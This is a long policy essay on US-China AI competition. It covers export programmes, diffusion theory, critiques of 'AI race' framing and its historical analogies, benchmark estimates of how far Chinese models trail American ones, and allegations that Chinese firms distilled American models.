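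The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full American AI stack to any country willing to join an American-led alliance, and warns that failing to meet these countries' demand would push them towards rivals. Executive Order 14320, issued the same day, required a programme to promote these exports and reduce other countries' reliance on adversaries' AI, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* explains. The programme works alongside Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

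The Commerce Department runs the programme by selecting consortia of companies that can together supply a whole system. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a full package includes AI hardware, data-centre storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. The rules exclude Chinese companies and technology. Selected consortia get faster export licence reviews, and American officials offer foreign buyers a "menu" of packages, as the department calls it.

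Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times what officials had expected, and quotes the Commerce official David Fogel calling the contest "a race America has to win". In November the department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection brings government support but does not guarantee a contract. A second route, due to open on 30 November, was for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers the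 buyer wants.

It is too early to tell whether the programme wins customers whom American companies would otherwise have lost. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that it could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. This is a fair worry. In *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Stan (2026) reports that the chosen companies include Salesforce, which already sells business software around the world. The number of consortia or signed deals won't show how many sales depended on the programme. The programme matters most where a buyer would otherwise have chosen a Chinese system, or could not have afforded an American one.

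Chinese developers reach foreign users more cheaply by giving models away. Developers have adapted Alibaba's Qwen family into more than 100,000 models shared on the website Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The commission describes a second source of advantage in robots and factories that use AI and produce data for improving it. It sees both as ways for a country to lead without having the best models.

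The number of adapted models overstates the commercial gain, since many have few users and Alibaba may earn nothing from them. Foreign developers also do not have to choose one country for everything. They can run Qwen on American chips in an American company's cloud, in which case China supplies the model and the United States earns most of the money. American firms use Chinese models too. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service.

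### Could frontier AI outrun diffusion?

Ding's historical cases may be a poor guide to AI because no earlier technology, including the electric motor, could help to install itself. An AI agent can rewrite a company's old software, draft new procedures and train the staff. Microsoft says AI is already spreading faster than any previous general-purpose technology. If the best models can also do the work of adoption, the country with the best models could come to lead in using AI as well.

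A more serious difficulty is that some uses don't need wide adoption. One intelligence agency with one very capable model could break into a rival's networks even if most firms in its own country had not yet adopted AI. A laboratory could use its models to design better ones. Average use across the economy would then matter much less than what a few organisations could do.

Supporters of the diffusion view can answer the first point fairly well. Opening a chatbot takes a minute, but a hospital has to test a new procedure, agree who is liable for mistakes, and persuade doctors to change their habits. A factory has to wait for its machines to wear out or pay to replace them early. Ding and Dafoe wrote in 2020 that effective diffusion of AI would take decades if it followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. That now looks too slow for software and other office work, but it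 remains plausible for much of industry and most of an army.

Those who expect a long competition have a weaker argument about hacking and AI research, because this work is already digital and a small group can do it. In these areas, their argument depends on rivals catching up quickly, defenders using the same tools, or limits to self-improvement, which are also an obstacle to the case for lasting dominance.

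### What the diffusion view predicts

If Ding is right, a country with weaker models can gain more from AI than the country with the best ones. In a hypothetical example, the leader's models halve the time needed for the work they help with, but people use them in only 20% of the economy's work, so the country saves 10% of its labour. A follower's models save only 30% of the time, but people use them in half of all work, so that country saves 15%. The leader's models would have to save 75% of the time to match it. CSIS thinks China could make substantial productivity gains in this way even if its models and chips lag.

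On Ding's account, the gains from AI should arrive years after the impressive models, and in ordinary industries such as construction, retail and transport as well as in AI companies. A six-month lead in models should have little effect on a country's growth rate if its rivals can get similar models soon afterwards. Restricting a rival's access to chips could still hurt it, because a country needs chips to run AI in millions of workplaces as well as to train it.

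Countries without frontier developers should also be able to do well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Microsoft estimates that a larger share of people already use AI in South Korea than in the United States. If Korean productivity then grows faster across many industries, that will support Ding's theory. The theory will have failed for AI if productivity and military strength instead track the quality of each country's best models, regardless of how widely the country has adopted AI.

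## The argument that "AI race" is a misleading and harmful description

Ding and those who expect a lasting winner disagree about how the contest will end, but both accept that two countries are competing for a prize. Another group of writers objects to the word "race" and makes four independent claims. They argue that AI has no finish line and that its leaders can't keep their knowledge to themselves. They see little evidence that China is rushing to build AGI. They think companies promote the idea of a race because it brings them contracts and lighter regulation. They also warn that governments can start a race by believing they are already in one.

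### No finish line, and few secrets

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that military AI has no equivalent of the moon landing that would settle the race, because each country can keep working to match whatever the other builds. They think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and then policing it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials should tell the public if they mean any of these by "winning".

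A leader in AI may also help its rivals catch up. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the method. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

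Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, because both depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn on the job. The lithography example complicates their argument, since those machines make the chips that frontier AI runs on. A country might fail to keep an algorithm secret and still control the hardware needed to use it on a large scale.

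Arbel and Tokson's argument that AI development has no finish line works well against the White House, which promises to win the AI race as the United States won the space race. It is less effective against Aschenbrenner, who expects self-improving AI to create one. They expect diminishing returns instead, but that is a forecast about AI, which can't be settled by studying the race metaphor.

Calling AI competition a "race" matters because officials draw conclusions from the word. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, called military AI a race when he ordered its wider use, and said the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, so he was accepting less reliable weapons in return for speed.

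### The "Manhattan Project" recommendation of 2024

The best-known dispute over evidence began on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners approved it. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill orders for it first.

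The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own evidence mostly showed the United States ahead. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found an American lead in models, advanced chips, total compute and cloud services, and described China's record in AI as "mixed success". It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. It also described heavy Chinese spending, including more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, which is good evidence that Beijing wants a strong AI industry.

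One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that Beijing was trying to build AGI and published his findings the same day in Obsolete, under the title *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending the American programme. Helberg did not respond to his request for comment.

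Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model. Those mistakes are embarrassing but minor, and the inconsistent definition of AGI is a bigger problem. The commission described AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, so Congress would have been funding a crash programme without knowing when it had succeeded.

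Some of Lovely's evidence is weaker. He pointed out that China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he put at about $190 billion in 2024 money, less than a quarter of the forecast world market. That target looks like ordinary industrial policy, but officials set it five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what they wanted in 2024.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, supported Lovely but also raised a harder question. For support, Gwern cited Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and had just met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. According to Gwern, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project. People there were worried about chips, Taiwan and an ageing population, and were quietly confident that China could copy any important breakthrough within a few years and make more money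 from it. This is a second-hand account of one person's trip, but it carries some weight because it went against what Hsu usually said.

Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year or two before China, every other capable country would know that AGI was possible, and Beijing would start its own crash programme. Washington could use its lead to hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy faster growth. Gwern thought that anyone who couldn't choose among these had no reason to race. The commission's recommendation covers contracts and supply priorities, but not what the United States would do after winning.

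Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Asked about losing control of AGI, he accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency.

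The commissioners had received classified briefings and could put secret material in a classified annex, so Lovely's search of the public text can't prove that they had no evidence. But Kuiken was arguing for acting without such evidence, which is a respectable argument for insurance but a much weaker claim than Helberg's. A year later the commission called for another sweeping national effort, this time in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

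Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke came to share Lovely's view. They wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that they saw no sign of a Manhattan-style project in China, and that the real race to AGI was "being run between U.S. companies". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, so the claim that China is not in the race holds only for the Chinese state. Beijing's wider aims are a separate question, but on the public record of 2024 and 2025 the critics had the stronger case on this point.

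### Who gains from the story

Seven years before the commission proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China already had one and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to The New Yorker. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* places the episode near the start of a long record of lobbying.

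In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, appearing before the Senate over the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors had a commercial interest in such warnings. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The same year he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for AI monopoly.

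Companies made the same argument against regulation. In 2024 California considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and tied every proposal to the rivalry, including one for looser copyright limits on training data.

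The race argument can support opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to call for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for research institutes that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the forthcoming paper that the investigation draws on, so the investigation is not independent of his article with Loke. Companies used the China argument and often got what they wanted, but the record doesn't establish how much the argument helped. The Pentagon, for example, might have bought Palantir's software anyway.

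### Abiri on deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines whether the companies' reasoning would work on its own terms. He calls the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race, and can fix any problems afterwards, "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this belief depends on three false promises.

He argues that a lead in AI won't last because the technology spreads too quickly. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This offers some support for his argument, but a small difference in test scores can hide an important lag, and the figures are well over a year old.

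Abiri also denies that regulation slows companies much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. The comparison is loose, because emissions rules gave carmakers a reason to build a new product that people wanted to buy, whereas a rule requiring tests for dangerous biological knowledge adds a cost and creates no such market. The testing rule may still be worth the cost.

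His best argument concerns security. In the near term, deregulation removes protections against cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, it could make biological weapons easier for small groups to build with AI's help, and eventually it could lead developers to deploy AGI they can't control. An American company's unsafe model can harm Americans whether or not China's models are worse. Someone who cares only about national security therefore has to consider the harm a missing safeguard could cause as well as the months saved by omitting it.

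Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. Regulators published draft rules for generative AI in 2023, then dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from the final version. They kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". The government thus relaxed some rules on business but kept political control. Abiri admits that the motives are harder to document in China, where officials deliberate in private.

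Appeals to the race don't always succeed, even in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the ban was necessary to beat China, but it never became law. California passed an AI law, Senate Bill 53, later that year.

### How belief in a race can create one

Arbel and Tokson explain the mechanism with the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. One state arms because it is afraid. Its rival sees the weapons but not the fear, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. They argue that calling AI development a race sets off the same cycle, because each side's spending looks like aggression to the other.

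Some of the evidence comes from the hawkish U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which found that American export controls and China's own ambitions had spurred the Chinese chip industry to develop faster. There is also some sign that the race framing has hurt Chinese advocates of caution. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its plan for winning the race, and a Chinese participant told people there that the plan's opening line made life very hard for those in China who wanted safety rules.

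Rivalry can also grow without anyone calling it a race. In May 2017, before American politicians had said much about an AI race, Google's AlphaGo program beat the best Chinese player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called the defeat their "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. China's State Council issued its AI plan two months after the match.

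The argument is easier to defend when it accepts that countries will compete over AI. Verity Harding accepts this in the Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), but argues that the arms-race framing encourages nationalism, leaves less room for collaboration and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. The historian Lawrence Freedman adds that domestic pressure can drive such contests as much as real strategic need. Race talk hasn't ruled out diplomacy, though. By spring 2026 the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI.

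### The missile gap

Lovely compares the alarm over Chinese AGI with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The official American estimate of 1959 projected that the Soviet Union would have 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and between 140 and 200 by mid-1961. According to a declassified Department of Defense history, a group of analysts checked the evidence in early 1960 and could identify only one operational site, at Tyuratam. Doubts persisted, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that only a satellite mission in late 1961 definitively proved that no missiles were hidden in unexplored parts of Siberia. By then the September 1961 estimate had cut the number to between 10 and 25, according to the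 military history site Weapons and Warfare. That was still too high, as records published by the State Department put the entire deployment of the first-generation Soviet missile at four launchers.

The parallel fits the alleged Chinese AGI project fairly well. In both cases, people made confident claims about a secretive rival, and those claims helped people who wanted to spend more. Lovely notes that OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap" with China a week before the commission reported that the United States was ahead in compute.

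The comparison with the Cold War "missile gap" doesn't fit Chinese AI as a whole. The Soviet missiles in the supposed gap didn't exist, whereas anyone can download and test many of China's models. Satellites could also settle how many launchers existed, but the dispute over AGI is largely about what a government intends.

The missile gap was a false alarm in 1960, but that did not mean the Soviet Union would stay weak. American analysts later estimated that it would have 205 to 235 launchers operating by mid-1964. The United States had built up its own missile force in the meantime, which may have encouraged the Soviet buildup, although Moscow had its own reasons to want missiles.

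### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began with a more reasonable fear, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis knew how able their former colleagues were. But Germany never mounted a bomb programme close to the American one in scale, and in late 1944 an Allied scientific mission in Strasbourg found papers showing how little it had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned that there was no German bomb to beat, but almost everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb that July.

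Gwern argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked what the bomb was for once Germany, the original rival, had dropped out of the race. He overstates his case by calling the German threat "an outright propaganda lie" by that stage, and he ignores the war with Japan, which gave American leaders another reason to continue. His argument is still a fair warning that a large project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. The Trinity test also showed other countries that a bomb would work.

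The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails because the project had a clear goal, a working bomb. CNAS (2025) rejected such analogies, arguing that AI has no clear endpoint. The Manhattan Project also had only one customer, a government at war, whereas AI companies have more than a billion users and would keep building better models even without a threat from China.

### What if the hawks are right?

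The lobbying record is a reason to ask Altman or Wang for evidence, but it can't show that they are wrong about China, because a claim can serve the people who make it and still be true.

Rivals also hide things. The commission pointed out that China built its first atomic bomb, tested in 1964, through a state programme called Project 596. During the missile-gap years, American officials complained that the Soviets were doing "all in their power" to deny them missile data, according to papers in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968). Abandoning the word "race" would not change this secrecy or the deeper causes of the rivalry. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, traces the rivalry to the two countries' different ideas of how to organise the world, and argues that China has a long record of evading the agreements it signs.

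This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that exposing the lobbyists settles the matter, but it is weaker support for a crash programme. Secrecy can hide weakness as well as strength, and the Soviets were hiding a very small force. If a lack of evidence counts as a sign that China is secretly sprinting, no discovery could ever show that it isn't.

A state project on the scale that American companies think AGI requires would also be hard to hide completely. Beijing would have to take scarce chips from its own companies and concentrate them in a few places. Transformer reported in 2026 that Beijing had made no concerted move to do so. A smaller effort built on a clever new method could still escape notice.

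Kuiken is right that waiting for proof is risky. But a crash programme could also give Beijing a reason to start the race that the programme was meant to win. Tracking where China's chips and electricity go, and protecting American laboratories from theft, would guard against a surprise with much less danger of provoking a race.

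## How far China's models trail America's, and whether a lead lasts

The newest estimates of China's lag run from about two months to a possible nine. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days. Six days earlier, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as American restrictions tighten. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who thought the gap had shrunk to two or three months. The Chinese state-owned newspaper also cited American analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who put the gap at about 3%.

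The estimates differ partly because the nine-month estimate is a forecast, while the others describe the present. Much of the remaining difference comes from how people convert test scores into a time lag.

### From test scores to months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from school examinations that works out how able each pupil is, and how hard each question is, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The models are the pupils and the test tasks are the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

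σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

CAISI rates models' capability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May 2026 results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

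The same 460-point gap looks much smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones. On tasks that DeepSeek completes 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time. On hard tasks that DeepSeek completes 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 60% of the time.

CAISI estimates the gap in months by drawing a trend line through the best American models' scores and finding when that line passed the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

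CAISI gives both scores a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between it and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the estimated lag by only about two weeks, far less than the choice of tests does.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro imply a lag of about two months, since they show it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But DeepSeek chose the tests it reported, while CAISI fixed its set of tests before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have practised on.

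Other groups compare different models or different skills. Epoch AI uses a similar statistical method to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. The UK AI Security Institute made the same comparison for hacking alone, as Clark describes in *Import AI 465*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examines a newer Chinese model. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which China Daily cites, gives the gap as a percentage.

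| Date | Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
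| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index, in China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Top Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months in May to six in July, but some of that improvement may come from a change in the tests used. The May results included a test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weaker areas, and the July results did not.

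How GLM-5.2 compares with American models can depend heavily on the test. On public problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, it scored 98%, slightly above the 95% of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the questions can leak into its training data. But PortBench is also much harder for every model, so the difference in results doesn't prove cheating.

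Percentages have a related problem. Most test scores can't go above 100%, so the leader's score stalls near the top while the follower's keeps rising. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap is only six points, but DeepSeek got two and a half times as many answers wrong. Estimates of the gap also differ by source. Stanford wrote that it had "effectively closed" at 2.7% in March, yet Bloomberg Intelligence still put it at about 9% in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg's figure for July, which fell to 3% by October. Bloomberg's figures show Chinese models improving on whatever it measures, but they don't show how far behind the models are in time.

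The gap tends to be wider on longer tasks. On 70 narrow hacking tests, the UK institute found that GLM-5.2 performed closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. When it had to chain its skills into a complete attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

All these comparisons use release dates, but companies may have a model for some time before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring, put the public gap at under two months by comparing Kimi K2.6 with Opus 4.6. Counting Mythos raised that estimate to about six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long each Chinese developer holds its models back, so a full correction isn't possible.

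The CAISI and Epoch figures deserve more weight than the percentages because their methods account for how hard each task is. They suggest a lag of four to eight months in the first half of 2026, but the scores behind them are rough. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 an index score of 151.6 in April, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. That range includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, which came out three days later.

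### Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that people see. It also cost 40% less than Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

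Moonshot itself conceded, in an announcement Clark quotes, that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) went through the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

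*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

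The institutes also ran K3 on the simulated company network they had used for GLM-5.2, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

This was a harsh comparison for K3. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured capabilities that the companies possess but ordinary customers can't fully use. That is the right choice for a question about national capability. The testers also capped the text each model could process, which may have hurt K3, since it typically uses far more text than its American rivals to reach its best scores, as thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3*.

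Estimates of how far K3 trailed American models in general ability still depended on the index. scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and fairly short coding problems, which matter to customers and were K3's strongest areas. thezvi guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four.

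Epoch's later scores barely changed this. scaling01's July calculation gave K3 about 155.5 and Fable 5 about 160. In October, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* put them at 158 and 163. Both scores rose, but the gap stayed at about five points. K3 was a real advance, and Axios had a good point about its price, but the model narrowed America's lead without eliminating it.

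### Looking back and looking ahead

The lags cited so far are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did.

Suppose a Chinese model is 8 points behind American models on Epoch's index. If American models have been gaining 24 points a year, they passed the Chinese model's level four months ago. If Chinese models gain 16 points a year, they need six months to reach today's American level, and by then American models will have improved further.

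scaling01 made this calculation for K3 and Mythos Preview, to which he gave an estimated score of 161. The trend for Chinese models as a group reached 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Moonshot's own trend got there on 23 December 2026, a gap of 8.6 months.

Those forward-looking gaps seem much longer than K3's backward-looking gap of about five months partly because scaling01 counted from April, when Mythos appeared. Measured from K3's release in July, Moonshot's gap was about five months, and the gap for Chinese models as a group was just under eight. The forward-looking gap is still longer, though not twice as long.

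These forecasts assume steady progress, which now looks less likely. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all access to computing power abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November aims to restrict that access.

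Longer gaps between a company's releases increase its average lag, because each model falls further behind until its successor arrives. If each new model is four months behind on release day and the company releases one every six months, its best model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every twelve months, the average rises to ten. Releases from other Chinese developers would offset some of this increase for China as a whole, unless the same restrictions delay them too.

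### Distillation

Distillation saves a follower money because much of the expensive work has already gone into the stronger model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, keep the answer if it is useful, and train its own system on it repeatedly (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

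Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, some of which describe the process openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described a similar method in April 2025, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages.

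So Chinese researchers do distil American models. How much the leading Chinese developers do it, and how much they gain, is harder to establish. The largest figures come from Anthropic, which has accused four companies of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. SCSP, a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, lists the alleged exchanges:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
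|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Nobody independent has checked these numbers, and they cover different periods. They are also a poor guide to which company has the best model. Moonshot built the strongest Chinese model of the summer with less than an eighth of Alibaba's alleged exchanges, and DeepSeek stayed competitive with a tiny fraction of them. But a few well-chosen answers may be worth more than millions of ordinary ones, so a low count doesn't show that a company gained little from the exchanges.

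*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of training on American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. At a meeting with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

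The defence is partly right, because developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own larger models, and it is not illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to train competitors. SCSP objects mainly to the false accounts and to "transfer stations", relay services that hide where a request comes from. It adds that using a relay doesn't prove a customer is distilling anything.

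The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, more specifically accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven results fit this. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company training on Claude's answers would get plenty of good programming examples and almost no serious hacking ones, which would fit K3's strength in programming and weakness in hacking. But a company that had focused on the skills customers pay for would get much the same result. Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when K3 appeared, enough time to influence the last stage of training but hardly the whole model.

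The best evidence that distillation matters came in November, when American companies made it harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. One anonymous source and one late model are thin evidence, but they are consistent with Washington's claim. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times its size because of a new design. If that is accurate, it supports the view that Chinese engineering deserves credit.

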